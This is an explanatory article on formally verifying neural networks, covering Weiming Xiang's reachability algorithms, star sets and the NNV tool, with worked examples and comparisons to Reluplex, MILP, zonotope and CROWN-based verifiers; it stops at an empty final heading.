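# Weiming Xiang's reachability methods for verifying neural networks: influence and limitations

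## What verifying a neural network means and how the main verifiers do it

Verifying a neural network means proving that its outputs meet a stated condition for every input in a given set. This matters most when the outputs control something physical, such as an aircraft, and a wrong output on an untested input could do harm. The field took shape around 2017 and 2018, when research groups published the first verifiers able to handle networks with hundreds of neurons.

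Weiming Xiang worked in one of those groups. Xiang completed a doctorate at Southwest Jiaotong University in 2014, with a thesis on formal methods for traffic systems. Xiang was a postdoctoral researcher at Vanderbilt University from 2016 to 2019 and then moved to Augusta University. With Hoang-Dung Tran and Taylor Johnson at Vanderbilt, Xiang developed some of the early methods for computing every output a network can produce from a given set of inputs.

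### The problem

A feedforward network passes numbers through a sequence of layers. Each layer multiplies the vector it receives by a matrix of weights, adds a vector of biases and applies an activation function to every entry: z_i = σ(W_i z_(i−1) + b_i). Much of the verification literature concerns the ReLU (rectified linear unit), an activation function that returns its input when positive and zero otherwise. A ReLU neuron is "on" when its input is positive and "off" when it is not. Once the state of every neuron is known, the network is a linear function of its input.

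A verification problem consists of a network f, a set X of inputs, and a specification that the output must satisfy for every input in X. In *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks*, a survey of the early tools, Liu, Strong and colleagues (2020) write the specification as a set Y and the claim to prove as "if x is in X, then f(x) is in Y". For an image classifier, X might contain every image whose pixels differ from a given photograph by at most some small amount, and Y every output that gives the correct label the highest score.

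The reachable set is the set of all outputs f(x) for x in X. The specification holds exactly when the reachable set lies inside Y. Because finding the exact set often takes too much computation, many verifiers compute an over-approximation, a set that is certain to contain the reachable set but may be larger. If the over-approximation lies inside Y, so does the reachable set, and the specification is proved. If part of it lies outside Y, the result is inconclusive, because that part may contain real outputs or only points the network never produces. The excess beyond the reachable set is called conservativeness, and it can prevent a verifier from proving that a safe network is safe.

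A verifier is sound if it never declares an unsafe network safe. It is complete if it always reaches a verdict, given enough time and memory. Soundness alone is easy to achieve, because a program that answered "unknown" to every question would be sound.

Testing cannot replace verification because no finite number of passed tests proves that a network meets its specification, although one failure is enough to refute it. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) used as its case study a prototype of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. In the prototype, 45 networks, each with five inputs and 300 ReLUs, replace a lookup table of more than two gigabytes. Engineers had tested the system in 1.5 million simulated encounters, but speeds, distances and angles vary continuously, so the tests leave gaps between them. Three ReLUs are enough to produce an error in such a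 gap. The function ReLU(k(x − c) + 1) − 2 ReLU(k(x − c)) + ReLU(k(x − c) − 1) equals 1 at x = c and 0 at every point further than 1/k from c. If k is ten million, a million evenly spaced tests between −1 and 1 can all miss the spike.

### Why the exact problem is hard

A neuron is unstable if its input can be positive or negative within the input set, so that a proof has to cover both cases. With n unstable neurons there are up to 2^n on/off patterns, which for the 300 ReLUs of an ACAS Xu network is about 10^90. A cleverer method might avoid going through them, but probably not always. Katz and colleagues argued that the problem is NP-complete, which puts it among the hardest problems whose solutions a computer can check quickly. Nobody has found a method for such problems whose running time stays manageable on every large instance. (Strictly, the NP-complete question is whether an input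 that violates the specification exists; a safety proof is the answer "no".)

Their argument starts from 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some assignment of true and false satisfies a list of clauses with three terms each. If true is 1 and false is 0, then 1 − ReLU(1 − q1 − q2 − q3) equals 1 when at least one of the three terms is true and 0 when none is. A network that adds up this expression over n clauses can output n only if some assignment satisfies all of them. Further ReLUs keep the inputs close to 0 or 1. A fast and complete verifier would therefore also solve 3-SAT fast. The same construction is now used to test verifiers for bugs. In *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) describe a benchmark of 100 random formulas encoded as networks, half of them satisfiable, with the right answers known in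 advance.

*Reachability in Simple Neural Networks* (Sälzer and Lange, 2022) repaired gaps in the original proof. Katz and colleagues had used the violating input itself as the solution to check, without showing that it can be written in reasonably few digits. Sälzer and Lange used the on/off pattern of the ReLUs instead. Once the pattern is fixed, every neuron is linear, and a linear program (optimizing a linear quantity under linear inequalities, which computers do quickly) decides whether any input fits the pattern and violates the specification. The problem is therefore easy when the number of ReLUs stays below a fixed limit, however many inputs there are. The difficulty comes from choosing the pattern, and the problem is hard even for networks with one hidden layer and one output.

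*Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy* (Soltanalian, 2026) includes perhaps the plainest demonstration that finding the largest output of a ReLU network is NP-hard, even with a single hidden layer. For any numbers p and q, ReLU(p − q) + ReLU(q − p) equals |p − q|. If each node of a graph is assigned a number between 0 and 1, a network with one hidden layer can compute this distance for every edge and add up the results. The sum is convex in each number, so each can be moved to either 0 or 1 without lowering the sum, and some maximum therefore has only zeros and ones. With such values, the sum counts the edges between the "0" nodes and the "1" nodes. Finding the network's largest output therefore means finding the largest possible count, which is the classic NP-hard problem MAX-CUT.

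Soltanalian's main theorem, built on 3-SAT, shows that adding small random noise to every weight does not remove the worst cases, under a standard assumption of complexity theory. In *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification*, Froese, Grillo and colleagues (2025) studied the brute-force method, which lists every region of the input space on which the network is linear. A network with d inputs, ℓ layers and n neurons per hidden layer can have on the order of n^((ℓ−1)d) regions. They showed that, under another standard assumption, no algorithm does essentially better in the worst case, even for networks with few inputs or few layers. These worst-case results reveal little about the networks people actually train, and Soltanalian does not claim that those are usually hard to verify. Practical verifiers depend on trained networks being easier to verify than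 the worst cases.

### An example network

The term used in the MAX-CUT construction is a convenient test case. Let x range over [−1, 1], let a = ReLU(x) and b = ReLU(−x), and let the output be y = a + b. The specification is "y is at most 1.6". Since y = |x|, its true range is [0, 1] and the specification holds. Both neurons are unstable, and each can reach 1, but not at the same input. A verifier that bounds them independently gets only y ≤ 2, which is too loose to prove the specification.

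### SMT solvers: Reluplex and Marabou

Satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solvers combine a search over true/false choices with a procedure for some branch of mathematics, here linear arithmetic. The verifier uses the solver to look for an input that violates the specification. The network is unsafe if the solver finds one and safe if it exhausts the cases without finding any, so the method is complete.

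In the example, the verifier must determine whether some x in [−1, 1] gives y > 1.6. If a is on, then x ≥ 0, so b must be off and y = x, which is at most 1. If a is off, then x ≤ 0, so b passes −x through and y = −x, which is also at most 1. Neither case violates the specification. Splitting on a alone settled both neurons, because fixing a narrowed the input range of b.

Reluplex (2017) tries to avoid even that split. It extends the simplex method, the standard algorithm for linear programs, and stores each ReLU as two variables, one for the neuron's input and one for its output. These may temporarily violate the ReLU relation, and the solver repairs them as it goes. In their worked example, Katz and colleagues use the equations of the network above and check whether y can lie between 0.5 and 1 when x is between 0 and 1. The solver starts with every variable at zero. It raises y to 0.5,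 then a to 0.5 to make the sum correct, then the input of a to match its output, and finally sets x to 0.5 and the input of b to −0.5. Every constraint now holds, so the solver has its answer without splitting. It splits a neuron only after five repairs to it have not lasted.

In the ACAS Xu experiments, splits on about a tenth of the ReLUs often fixed all the others. Proving one property on 41 networks still took about 110 hours of computing and 1.5 million splits, and the verifier timed out on four more networks. An SMT verifier spends its time on these splits and the simplex steps between them. Katz and colleagues also conceded that, although their method is sound, their program could not guarantee soundness because it used rounded floating-point arithmetic for speed.

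Marabou began as a new implementation of Reluplex but no longer uses the Reluplex procedure by default. According to *Marabou 2.0* (Wu, Isac and colleagues, 2024), the tool now adds up how far the current values violate all the ReLU constraints and tries to reduce that total to zero. It splits on the neuron with the largest effect on the total. At every stage of the search, it also recomputes bounds by the linear method that CROWN uses, described below. For a safe verdict, it can produce a certificate that a separate checker then confirms, which partly addresses the worry about rounding. Marabou did not enter the 2026 competition. NeuralSAT, which did, keeps the SMT search and combines it with over-approximations of the network.

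### Mixed-integer linear programming

A mixed-integer linear program (MILP) is a linear program in which some variables must be whole numbers. NSVerify and MIPVerify, both from the field's first years, translate the network into such a program and leave the rest to a general-purpose solver. Each unstable neuron gets one binary variable. In the version that Sälzer and Lange give, the neuron a = ReLU(x) becomes

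a − s = x, a ≥ 0, s ≥ 0, a ≤ M(1 − t), s ≤ M t,

where t is 0 or 1 and M is a number at least as large as |x| can get. With t = 0 the slack s vanishes and a = x, so the neuron is on. With t = 1 the output a vanishes and the neuron is off. A suitable M exists for every neuron only if the input set is bounded.

The solver then maximizes y by branch and bound. It first lets every t take any value between 0 and 1, which gives an ordinary linear program whose maximum is at least the true maximum. If that bound does not decide whether the property holds, the solver fixes one t at 0 and at 1, bounds each case, and splits further only where needed. In the example with M = 1, the first linear program has a maximum of 1, which x = 1 attains, so the true maximum is 1. This is below 1.6, and the solver does not need to branch. With M = 10, the first linear program allows y to reach 10, and the solver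 must branch on both neurons to reach the same answer. Good bounds on each neuron therefore greatly reduce branching, and a MILP verifier divides its time between computing these bounds and solving linear programs.

This weakens an early comparison between Reluplex and Gurobi, a commercial MILP solver. Katz and colleagues gave Gurobi eight ACAS Xu queries with a limit of four hours each. Gurobi solved three in about a second each and timed out on the other five, while Reluplex solved all eight in at most 93 seconds each. But they had set M to "a very large positive constant", which is close to the least favourable encoding. Marabou now offers a MILP mode because its developers found that Gurobi and their own search do well on different problems.

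### Abstract interpretation and zonotopes

Abstract interpretation comes from the analysis of ordinary software. Instead of individual values, the verifier passes a simple shape through the network layer by layer, enlarging it where necessary so that it always contains the true values. AI2, published in 2018, brought the idea to neural networks. Liu and colleagues group AI2 with Xiang's algorithms as layer-by-layer reachability methods.

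The usual shape is a zonotope, which is a centre plus a sum of fixed vectors, each multiplied by its own free number between −1 and 1. Multiplying a zonotope by a layer's weights and adding the biases gives another zonotope exactly. An unstable ReLU generally produces a set that is not a zonotope, so the verifier encloses the ReLU in a sloping band. If the neuron's input x lies between l < 0 and u > 0, the band has slope u/(u − l) and half-width −ul/(2(u − l)), and the half-width is multiplied by a new free number.

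In the example l = −1 and u = 1, so a lies in 0.5x + 0.25 ± 0.25 and b lies in −0.5x + 0.25 ± 0.25. The x terms cancel in the sum, so y lies in 0.5 ± 0.5, which is [0, 1]. This proves the specification without a case split or a linear program. The zonotope method works here because it expresses the bounds on both neurons in terms of the same x.

The zonotope loses some information. In this network, y is also always at least x, but the zonotope contains the impossible combination x = 1, y = 0, so the verifier returns "unknown" for that statement. Most of the computation in a single pass is matrix multiplication, which grows as each unstable neuron adds another vector. A single pass is sound but incomplete, so current zonotope tools add splitting. PyRAT, from the French research agency CEA, splits the input set on small problems and the ReLUs on larger ones. CORA, from the Technical University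 of Munich, splits both and processes many zonotopes at once on a graphics processor.

### Linear bound propagation with branch and bound

CROWN, also from 2018, encloses each neuron between two straight lines instead of a band. For an unstable ReLU, the upper line is u(x − l)/(u − l), and the lower line is αx for any slope α between 0 and 1. The verifier substitutes these lines backwards from the output, layer by layer, until it has a bound that is linear in the network's input. The extreme value of that bound over a box of inputs is easy to compute. In the example, the upper lines are a ≤ (x + 1)/2 and b ≤ (1 − x)/2. Adding them gives a + b ≤ 1, which proves the specification.

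Being able to choose the slopes of the lower lines lets the verifier prove that y is at least x, which the zonotope could not do. The proof needs a lower bound of at least 0 on a + b − x. With slope 0 for both neurons, the bound is −x, which can be as low as −1. With slope 1 for a and slope 0 for b, the bound is x + 0 − x = 0, which is enough. α-CROWN, a later version, searches for good slopes by gradient ascent, the same kind of gradual adjustment that trains networks.

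Bound propagation alone is incomplete. α,β-CROWN, the leading tool built on it, adds branch and bound. It splits an unstable neuron into its on and off cases, bounds both, and keeps splitting where the bounds are too loose to decide the property. The β stands for adjustable weights that add each case's condition, such as x ≥ 0, to the bound. Once every neuron has a fixed state, the network is linear, so the combination is complete in principle. For smaller networks, the tool also calls a MILP solver and gives it the tight bounds it needs. SuperSimple, another 2026 entrant, deliberately omits branching. It searches for a violating input, tries CROWN and then α-CROWN, and otherwise returns "unknown".

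Each bound takes little computation, especially on a graphics processor, so the running time depends mainly on the number of cases. Verification of ACAS Xu has clearly become faster. The original runs took anything from seconds to days, and some never finished, while the 2026 competition allowed 116 seconds per query. For larger networks, exponential growth in the number of cases is still an obstacle. Ladner and colleagues report that α,β-CROWN, given up to 1,000 seconds per query, left 2,994 of 60,000 robustness queries on six image classifiers undecided. On the hardest of the six networks, 14 percent of queries were undecided, although all six had been trained specifically to be provably robust.

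## Xiang's three algorithms for a single network and what they cost

Before they turned to neural networks, Xiang, Tran and Johnson computed reachable sets for switched linear systems, whose dynamics switch among several linear models. In 2017 and 2018 they published three algorithms for a single feedforward network. Maximum sensitivity and specification-guided bisection both divide the input set into boxes and compute a set that contains all the outputs from each box. Exact polytope propagation computes the exact reachable set of a ReLU network by propagating polytopes through it. The box methods become too slow as the number of inputs grows, and the polytope method becomes too slow as the number of neurons grows.

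### Maximum sensitivity

In *Output Reachable Set Estimation and Verification for Multi-Layer Neural Networks*, Xiang, Tran and Johnson (2017) defined a network's maximum sensitivity as the furthest any output can move when each input moves by at most δ. They needed this quantity because running a network at one input does not guarantee what it will output for nearby inputs.

The algorithm lays a grid of cells over the input set. Each cell is a box that extends a distance δ, its radius, from its centre c in every direction. For each cell, the algorithm takes these steps:

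1. It runs the network at c and keeps the value of every neuron.
2. For each neuron in the first layer, it finds the largest and smallest input the neuron can receive from the cell. These are w·c + θ ± δ(|w_1| + … + |w_n|), where w holds the neuron's weights and θ is its bias.
3. It applies the activation function to both ends and measures how far the more distant result lies from the neuron's value at c.
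4. It takes the largest of these distances in the layer as the δ for the next layer, and repeats steps 2 to 4 up to the output.

The last distance, ε, is the radius of a box around the network's output at c that contains every output from the cell. The union of these boxes over all cells contains the reachable set. Step 3 requires a monotone activation function, one that never decreases, because otherwise the extreme inputs might not produce the extreme outputs. ReLU, the logistic function and tanh are all monotone.

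To verify a specification, the algorithm first checks the outputs at the centres. If any centre inside the input set has an output in the unsafe region, it returns "unsafe". If none does and the union of boxes avoids the unsafe region, it returns "safe". Otherwise it returns "uncertain".

The example network from the previous section is y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), with x between −1 and 1. A single cell covering this range has centre 0 and radius 1. Both neurons output 0 at the centre and can reach 1, so the radius for the next layer is 1. The output adds two values that may each differ from 0 by up to 1 in either direction, which gives a range of [−2, 2]. This range is too loose to prove that y is at most 1.6.

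Using two cells, centred at −0.5 and 0.5, lowers the maximum to 1.5, which proves the specification. The bound is still loose because the algorithm uses one radius for the whole layer. In the right-hand cell, ReLU(−x) is always 0, but it gets the same radius of 0.5 as ReLU(x). In this example, cells of radius δ give a maximum of 1 + δ, so the bound approaches the true maximum of 1 only as the cells shrink.

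In their main test, Xiang and colleagues trained a network with five hidden neurons to predict the position of the tip of a two-jointed robotic arm from its joint angles. The training data included only cases with both angles between 75 and 105 degrees. The specification required the predicted position to stay inside a rectangle whenever both angles were between 60 and 120 degrees, a wider range than the training data covered. With δ = 0.05 radians, the algorithm returned "uncertain". The researchers then ran 5,000 random simulations and found no violation, but this did not prove that the specification held for all angles in the range. With δ = 0.02, the algorithm proved that it did. The proof applies to the network's predictions and does not show that they match the real arm's position.

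With two inputs, smaller cells add little running time. On a random network of the same size, reducing δ from 0.1 to 0.0125 raised the number of cells from 25 to 1,600 and the running time from 0.04 to 0.25 seconds. But the number of cells grows exponentially with the number of inputs. An n-dimensional box with sides of length 1 needs ⌈1/(2δ)⌉^n cells, where the brackets mean rounding up. At δ = 0.05, this is 100 cells for two inputs, 100,000 for the five inputs of ACAS Xu, and 10^784 for the 784 pixels of a standard image of a handwritten digit.

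### Exact polytopes for ReLU networks

*Reachable Set Computation and Safety Verification for Neural Networks with ReLU Activations* (Xiang, Tran and Johnson, 2017) gives up generality, handling only ReLU networks, to compute the exact reachable set. The method works because a ReLU layer is linear wherever its on/off pattern is fixed.

Suppose the inputs to a layer of n neurons form a polytope. For each pattern h, let P_h be the diagonal matrix with a 1 for every neuron that is on and a 0 for every neuron that is off. The inputs that produce this pattern satisfy

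P_h(Wx + θ) ≥ 0 and (I − P_h)(Wx + θ) ≤ 0,

where I is the identity matrix. These are linear inequalities, so the inputs form a smaller polytope, which may be empty. On that polytope, the layer's output is P_h(Wx + θ). This is a linear function, so the outputs form a polytope too. The algorithm goes through all 2^n patterns, drops the empty pieces and passes the others to the next layer.

In the example, the layer receives the pair (x, −x). When the first neuron is on and the second is off, x runs from 0 to 1 and the outputs are (x, 0). When the first is off and the second is on, x runs from −1 to 0 and the outputs are (0, −x). Both neurons are off only at x = 0, and they are never both on. Adding the two outputs gives [0, 1] for each of the first two cases and the point 0 for the third. The union of these sets is [0, 1], which is the true reachable set.

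The preprint's displayed formula for a layer with some neurons on and others off mistakenly omits the factor P_h, which sets the "off" neurons to zero, although the derivation for a single ReLU function includes it. Without that factor, the example would give x + (−x) = 0 on both halves, and a verifier would wrongly accept the claim that y never exceeds 0.5. The researchers' program probably did not have this error, since all 8,000 sampled outputs in their test fell inside the computed set.

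That test used a random network with three inputs, two outputs and seven hidden layers of seven neurons. If the input set consists of N polytopes, the output can consist of up to N · 2^m polytopes, where m is the total number of hidden neurons. Here that limit is 2^49, or about 563 trillion, but the algorithm found only 1,250 polytopes. Most activation patterns are impossible when there are few inputs. Seven planes cut three-dimensional space into at most 64 pieces, so at least half of the first layer's 128 patterns had to be empty. Only 20 pieces remained after that layer. The computation took 1,238 seconds on a laptop, or 705 seconds in parallel on four cores.

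The algorithm is impractical for larger networks because it tests every pattern for emptiness, even though few polytopes survive. A hidden layer of an ACAS Xu network has 50 neurons, which gives about 10^15 patterns. At a million tests per second, testing them all for a single incoming polytope would take about 36 years. SMT and MILP verifiers have the same patterns to consider, but once the states of a few neurons rule out a violation, they can skip every pattern that contains those states. A method that builds the whole output set cannot skip a pattern just because it leads to no violation.

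Processing each polytope also takes a lot of computation. To apply the linear part of a layer, the version that Liu and colleagues programmed converts the polytope from inequalities to corner points, moves the corners and converts back. A 50-dimensional box has only 100 inequalities but about 10^15 corners. Zago, Camponogara and Antonelo (2023), in *Vertex-based reachability analysis for verifying ReLU deep neural networks*, kept the corner points throughout, which reduces the linear step to one matrix multiplication per corner. But their method must solve a small optimization problem for each pair of corners to determine whether they share an edge. They reported that their exact version outperformed earlier reachability methods on ACAS Xu. Xiang's group replaced the polytopes with star sets, which need little computation for the linear step.

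### Specification-guided bisection

A uniform grid wastes computation on inputs whose outputs are far from the unsafe region. *Specification-Guided Safety Verification for Feedforward Neural Networks* (Xiang, Tran and Johnson, 2018) therefore uses the specification to choose where to use small boxes. The algorithm starts with one box around the whole input set and computes a box that contains all its outputs. If the output box misses the unsafe region, the algorithm discards the input box as safe. If they overlap, it cuts the input box in half and repeats the check on each half. It returns "safe" when no boxes are left, and "uncertain" when a box narrower than a preset tolerance still gives an output box that touches the unsafe region. It never returns "unsafe", because it does not run the network at individual inputs.

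The output boxes come from interval arithmetic, which gives each neuron a lower and an upper bound. To find the lowest input a neuron can receive, the algorithm multiplies each positive weight by the lower bound of the value it acts on and each negative weight by the upper bound, then sums the products and adds the bias. Swapping the bounds gives the highest input. Applying the activation function to both results gives the neuron's output interval. The printed formulas omit this last step, although the text before them relies on it. Each neuron now has its own interval, which removes the loss caused by using one radius for all of them.

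In the example, both neurons get the interval [0, 1], so y gets [0, 2], which overlaps the unsafe values above 1.6. Interval arithmetic keeps a range for each neuron but no record that both depend on the same x. One bisection at 0 is enough here, because one of the neurons is then off throughout each half. Both halves give [0, 1] for y, which proves the specification.

Smaller boxes always help eventually, and Xiang and colleagues derived a bound on how much. The excess width of the output interval is at most γ times the width of the input box, with

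γ = ξ^L · ‖W_1‖ · … · ‖W_L‖.

Here L is the number of layers, ξ is the steepest slope of the activation function (1 for ReLU), and ‖W‖ is the largest sum of absolute weights into any one neuron of the layer. If ten ReLU layers each have ‖W‖ = 2, then γ is 1,024, and the input boxes must be about 0.0001 wide to guarantee an excess below 0.1. The true excess may be much smaller, but the formula explains why plain intervals do badly on deep networks.

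On small problems, the algorithm needed far fewer intervals than a uniform grid. For a random network with two inputs and five hidden layers of ten neurons, it needed 4,095 intervals and 21 seconds, while maximum sensitivity needed 111,556 intervals and 294 seconds. For the robotic arm, it needed 15 intervals instead of 729.

The most ambitious test involved a digit classifier with 400 inputs, one for each pixel of a 20-by-20 image, and 25 hidden neurons. Changing a four-by-four patch in the top left corner could turn a "2" into a "1". For a three-by-three patch, the algorithm proved after 512 bisections that no change of up to 0.5 per pixel would alter the answer, and it went on to prove the same for all 5,000 images in the set. Only nine of the 400 inputs varied, however, and they lay in a corner, where digits seldom have ink. Halving each of nine ranges once gives 2^9 = 512 boxes. Doing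 the same for all 400 pixels would give about 10^120. Bisection guided by the specification thus postpones the growth with the number of inputs but does not remove it. (Xiang's simulation-guided method of 2020, developed for control systems, is another attempt to place the cuts better.)

### ReluVal and the cost of tighter bounds

Interval arithmetic is the "box" version of abstract interpretation and the simplest kind of bound propagation. It bounds each neuron with constants instead of linear formulas. On a digit classifier with ten hidden layers of 20 neurons, Liu and colleagues computed interval bounds for every neuron in about 0.1 milliseconds, compared with 9 milliseconds for zonotopes and 30 seconds for linear programming. But the intervals were the loosest of all the bounds they compared, and the gap generally widened in deeper layers.

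ReluVal, a verifier from Columbia University (Wang, Pei and colleagues, 2018, *Formal Security Analysis of Neural Networks using Symbolic Intervals*), combined bisection with tighter bounds. It kept each neuron's bounds as linear formulas in the network's inputs for as long as possible. In the paper's worked example, x lies in [4, 6] and y in [1, 5], two hidden neurons compute 2x + 3y and x + y, and the output is the first minus the second, which must not exceed 20. Plain intervals give [11, 27] minus [5, 11], or [0, 22], which is inconclusive because the upper bound exceeds 20. Subtracting the formulas gives x + 2y, which lies in [6, 16] and so proves the specification. Plain intervals can also prove it, but only after a bisection, which narrows their result to [2, 20].

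ReluVal loses this advantage at unstable neurons, where it replaces the formula with numeric bounds. Both neurons in the ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) example are unstable, so ReluVal would also start with [0, 2] and need one bisection. But bisection makes more neurons stable, which lets ReluVal keep the formulas through more layers. ReluVal also uses the network's gradients to choose which input to bisect, whereas Xiang's published algorithm does not specify how to choose. Wang and colleagues found ReluVal 200 times faster than Reluplex on average, and it proved within four hours a property on which Reluplex had timed out after five days.

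In 2017, Xiang's group used maximum sensitivity to bound each neuron from below and above, which gives it a good claim to the basic idea of obtaining formal guarantees for neural networks from interval arithmetic. Wang and colleagues believed their later system, ReluVal, was the first to do this. ReluVal made the idea competitive with the solvers of the time.

### The verdict of Liu and colleagues

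The names MaxSens, for maximum sensitivity, and ExactReach, for the exact polytopes, come from the 2020 survey by Liu and colleagues, not from Xiang and colleagues. Liu and colleagues class ExactReach as sound and complete and MaxSens as sound but incomplete. They conclude that ExactReach "does not scale", because the number of polytopes grows exponentially with each layer. The running time of MaxSens grows slowly with the number of layers but quickly with the number of inputs, and its error builds up from layer to layer. They present specification-guided bisection as a remedy for the wasteful grid.

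Their benchmarks support these judgements. One set tested 150 robustness properties of digit classifiers with up to six hidden layers, most of them 256 neurons wide. Each method had 2,500 seconds per property. ExactReach finished none. MaxSens finished quickly but confirmed very few of the true properties. On an ACAS Xu property, made easier by fixing three of the five inputs, ExactReach timed out after 24 hours. MaxSens wrongly returned "violated" after 0.44 seconds. Reluplex proved the property in 49 minutes, and a method based on convex relaxation proved it in under a millisecond.

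Liu and colleagues wrote their own versions of all the algorithms and put readability before speed, so these figures partly reflect the programming. Their ExactReach took 56 seconds on a toy network with four hidden neurons, which the difficulty of the problem can hardly explain. In the survey, Reluplex, ReluVal and Planet (an early solver-based verifier) also finished none of the 150 digit properties, although ReluVal had proved 39 percent of 5,000 digit images robust in Wang and colleagues' own tests. MaxSens gave a wrong answer because the survey's program prints "violated" whenever the over-approximation leaves the permitted region, where Xiang's algorithm would return "uncertain". But the survey's version is tighter than the original, because it gives each neuron its own radius, and it still could not prove the property. The time-outs of ExactReach are also hard to blame on the programming,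 since a layer of 256 neurons has about 10^77 patterns to test.

### What the methods offered in return

The two box methods accept any monotone activation function, which was unusual at the time. Reluplex and the early MILP verifiers handled only ReLU and other piecewise linear functions. Xiang and colleagues noted that an earlier approach to smooth functions, which replaced them with piecewise approximations, had handled networks with at most 20 hidden neurons. CROWN soon matched the box methods' generality using linear bounds.

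A reachable set can also be checked against more than one specification, whereas a solver such as Reluplex has to start again when the specification changes. After computing 1,250 polytopes, Xiang and colleagues used linear programs to check them against two unsafe squares, without another pass through the network. The set did not intersect the first square, so the network was safe with respect to it, but it did intersect the second, which proved the network unsafe. Specification-guided bisection gives up part of this benefit for speed. Its output boxes remain valid for any specification, but they are tight only near the unsafe region that guided the cuts.

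## Star sets, the NNV tool and its standing today

In *Star-Based Reachability Analysis of Deep Neural Networks* (2019), Tran, Manzanas Lopez and colleagues replaced the exact method's polytopes with star sets, which make the linear part of each layer quick to compute. Star sets became the core of NNV (Neural Network Verification), a tool that Johnson's group at Vanderbilt still develops and enters in the field's annual competition.

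### What a star set is

A star set has a centre c, fixed vectors v_1, …, v_m, and linear inequalities that limit how much of each vector may be added:

Θ = { c + α_1 v_1 + … + α_m v_m : Cα ≤ d }.

We call the numbers α_i coefficients to distinguish them from the network's weights. If the only inequalities are −1 ≤ α_i ≤ 1, the star set is a zonotope. With other inequalities, it can represent any polytope exactly. The simplest way to do this is to put the centre at 0, use one unit vector per coordinate and keep the polytope's inequalities.

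The linear part of a layer maps x to Wx + b. It turns a star set with centre c and vectors v_1, …, v_m into one with centre Wc + b and vectors Wv_1, …, Wv_m, which takes m + 1 matrix-vector multiplications. The inequalities stay the same because they limit only the coefficients of the vectors, whereas a polytope's inequalities limit the points themselves and so change at every layer.

Splitting a star set in two is also fast, since a condition such as x_i ≥ 0 becomes one more inequality on the coefficients. The slow operation is finding the range of a coordinate, which requires solving two linear programs. Tran and colleagues took the representation from earlier work on verifying large linear systems.

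### Exact and approximate propagation

The exact algorithm goes through a layer one neuron at a time. If a neuron is always on within the star set, the set stays the same. If it is always off, the algorithm sets that coordinate to zero in the centre and in every vector. If the neuron is unstable, the algorithm splits the star set into an "on" part and an "off" part and applies the matching rule above to each.

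In the example y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), the two neurons receive (x, −x), which is a star set with centre (0, 0), one vector (1, −1) and −1 ≤ α ≤ 1. The first neuron is unstable, so the algorithm splits the set at α = 0. Where α ≥ 0, the second neuron outputs zero, so y = α. Where α ≤ 0, the first neuron outputs zero, so y = −α. Each half gives the true range of y, [0, 1]. In the worst case, however, a network with N neurons produces 2^N star sets.

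The same coefficients describe both the inputs and the outputs of each piece, so the algorithm can recover every input that violates a specification, while Reluplex would return only one. If the specification were "y is at most 0.8", the unsafe outputs would have α > 0.8 or α < −0.8. Since x = α, the violating inputs would be those with x > 0.8 or x < −0.8.

The approximate algorithm never splits. For an unstable neuron whose input x_i lies between l and u, it introduces a new coefficient β for the neuron's output, with three inequalities:

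β ≥ 0, β ≥ x_i, β ≤ u(x_i − l)/(u − l).

These star sets enclose the graph of the ReLU in a triangle with half the area of the zonotope's sloping band. In the example, the outputs satisfy β_1 ≤ (x + 1)/2 and β_2 ≤ (1 − x)/2, so y ≤ 1. Both outputs are at least 0, so y lies in [0, 1], which proves the original specification without a split. The star set also proves that y ≥ x, because β_1 ≥ x and β_2 ≥ 0. The zonotope could not prove this, and CROWN can do so only with the right slopes. The star set is still an over-approximation, because it allows y = 1 at x = 0.

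Each unstable neuron adds a coefficient and three inequalities, so the linear programs grow from layer to layer. To solve fewer of them, NNV first estimates each neuron's range from the ranges of the coefficients alone. It then solves linear programs only for neurons that may be unstable.

### The gain over polytopes

On the ACAS Xu networks, Tran and colleagues found that the exact star method was more than 70 times faster than a polytope program and about 19 times faster than Reluplex. The approximate star method was about 118 times faster than Reluplex. The polytope program came from *Parallelizable Reachability Analysis Algorithms for Feed-Forward Neural Networks*, by Tran, Musau and colleagues, and was not Xiang's 2017 algorithm. It already split one neuron at a time, so the 70-fold gain is probably due mostly to the star sets themselves. The speedup over Reluplex is harder to attribute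 to star sets because the exact star method ran on several processor cores.

Other exact methods soon overtook star sets in speed, if star sets were ever the fastest. In *NNV* (2020), Tran, Yang and colleagues checked two ACAS Xu properties on all 45 networks. Exact star sets took 1,371 seconds on the first property and 470 on the second, while ReluVal took 416 and 27. Approximate star sets took 52 seconds on the first property, but proved it for 29 of the 42 networks that satisfy it. Zonotopes proved it for two. *A Review of Formal Methods applied to Machine Learning* (2021) mentions a then-unpublished method based on face lattices that outperformed exact star sets on the same networks.

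### ImageStar

*Verification of Deep Convolutional Neural Networks Using ImageStars* (Tran, Bak and colleagues, 2020) extended the method to image classifiers. In an ImageStar, the centre and the vectors are images. Because a convolution is linear, the verifier applies it to each of these images and leaves the inequalities unchanged.

Max pooling, which keeps the largest value in each small block of pixels, needs more work. If the two largest pixels in a block are 4 + α and 3, with α between −2 and 2, the exact algorithm splits the set at α = −1, where they are equal. The approximate algorithm introduces a new coefficient that is at least 4 + α, at least 3 and at most 6. Linear programs are again the bottleneck. An image layer of 224 by 224 pixels with 32 channels has 1.6 million values, each needing one program for its lower bound and one for its upper. At a hundredth of a second per program,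 bounding them all would take about nine hours.

Tran and colleagues compared ImageStar with DeepZ, which uses zonotopes, and DeepPoly, which bounds each neuron between two lines much as CROWN does. They trained three digit classifiers and allowed bright pixels to turn almost black. DeepZ proved no cases. On the medium-sized network, in the hardest setting, ImageStar proved 88 of 100 cases and DeepPoly proved 38. On the small network, ImageStar proved 71 and DeepPoly 65. Tran and colleagues had reimplemented both rival methods in NNV, so the timings partly reflect their own code. For one image, their zonotope version took 93 seconds and ImageStar took 0.74, although zonotopes had been the fastest method in the ACAS Xu tests.

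Tran and colleagues also verified VGG16 and VGG19, two image classifiers with more than 100 million parameters each. However, each input set was a segment covering only one or two ten-millionths of the straight line from a photograph of a bell pepper to an altered version that fools the network. They acknowledged that all methods, including their own, scale to large networks "only for small input sets".

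### NNV and the question of credit

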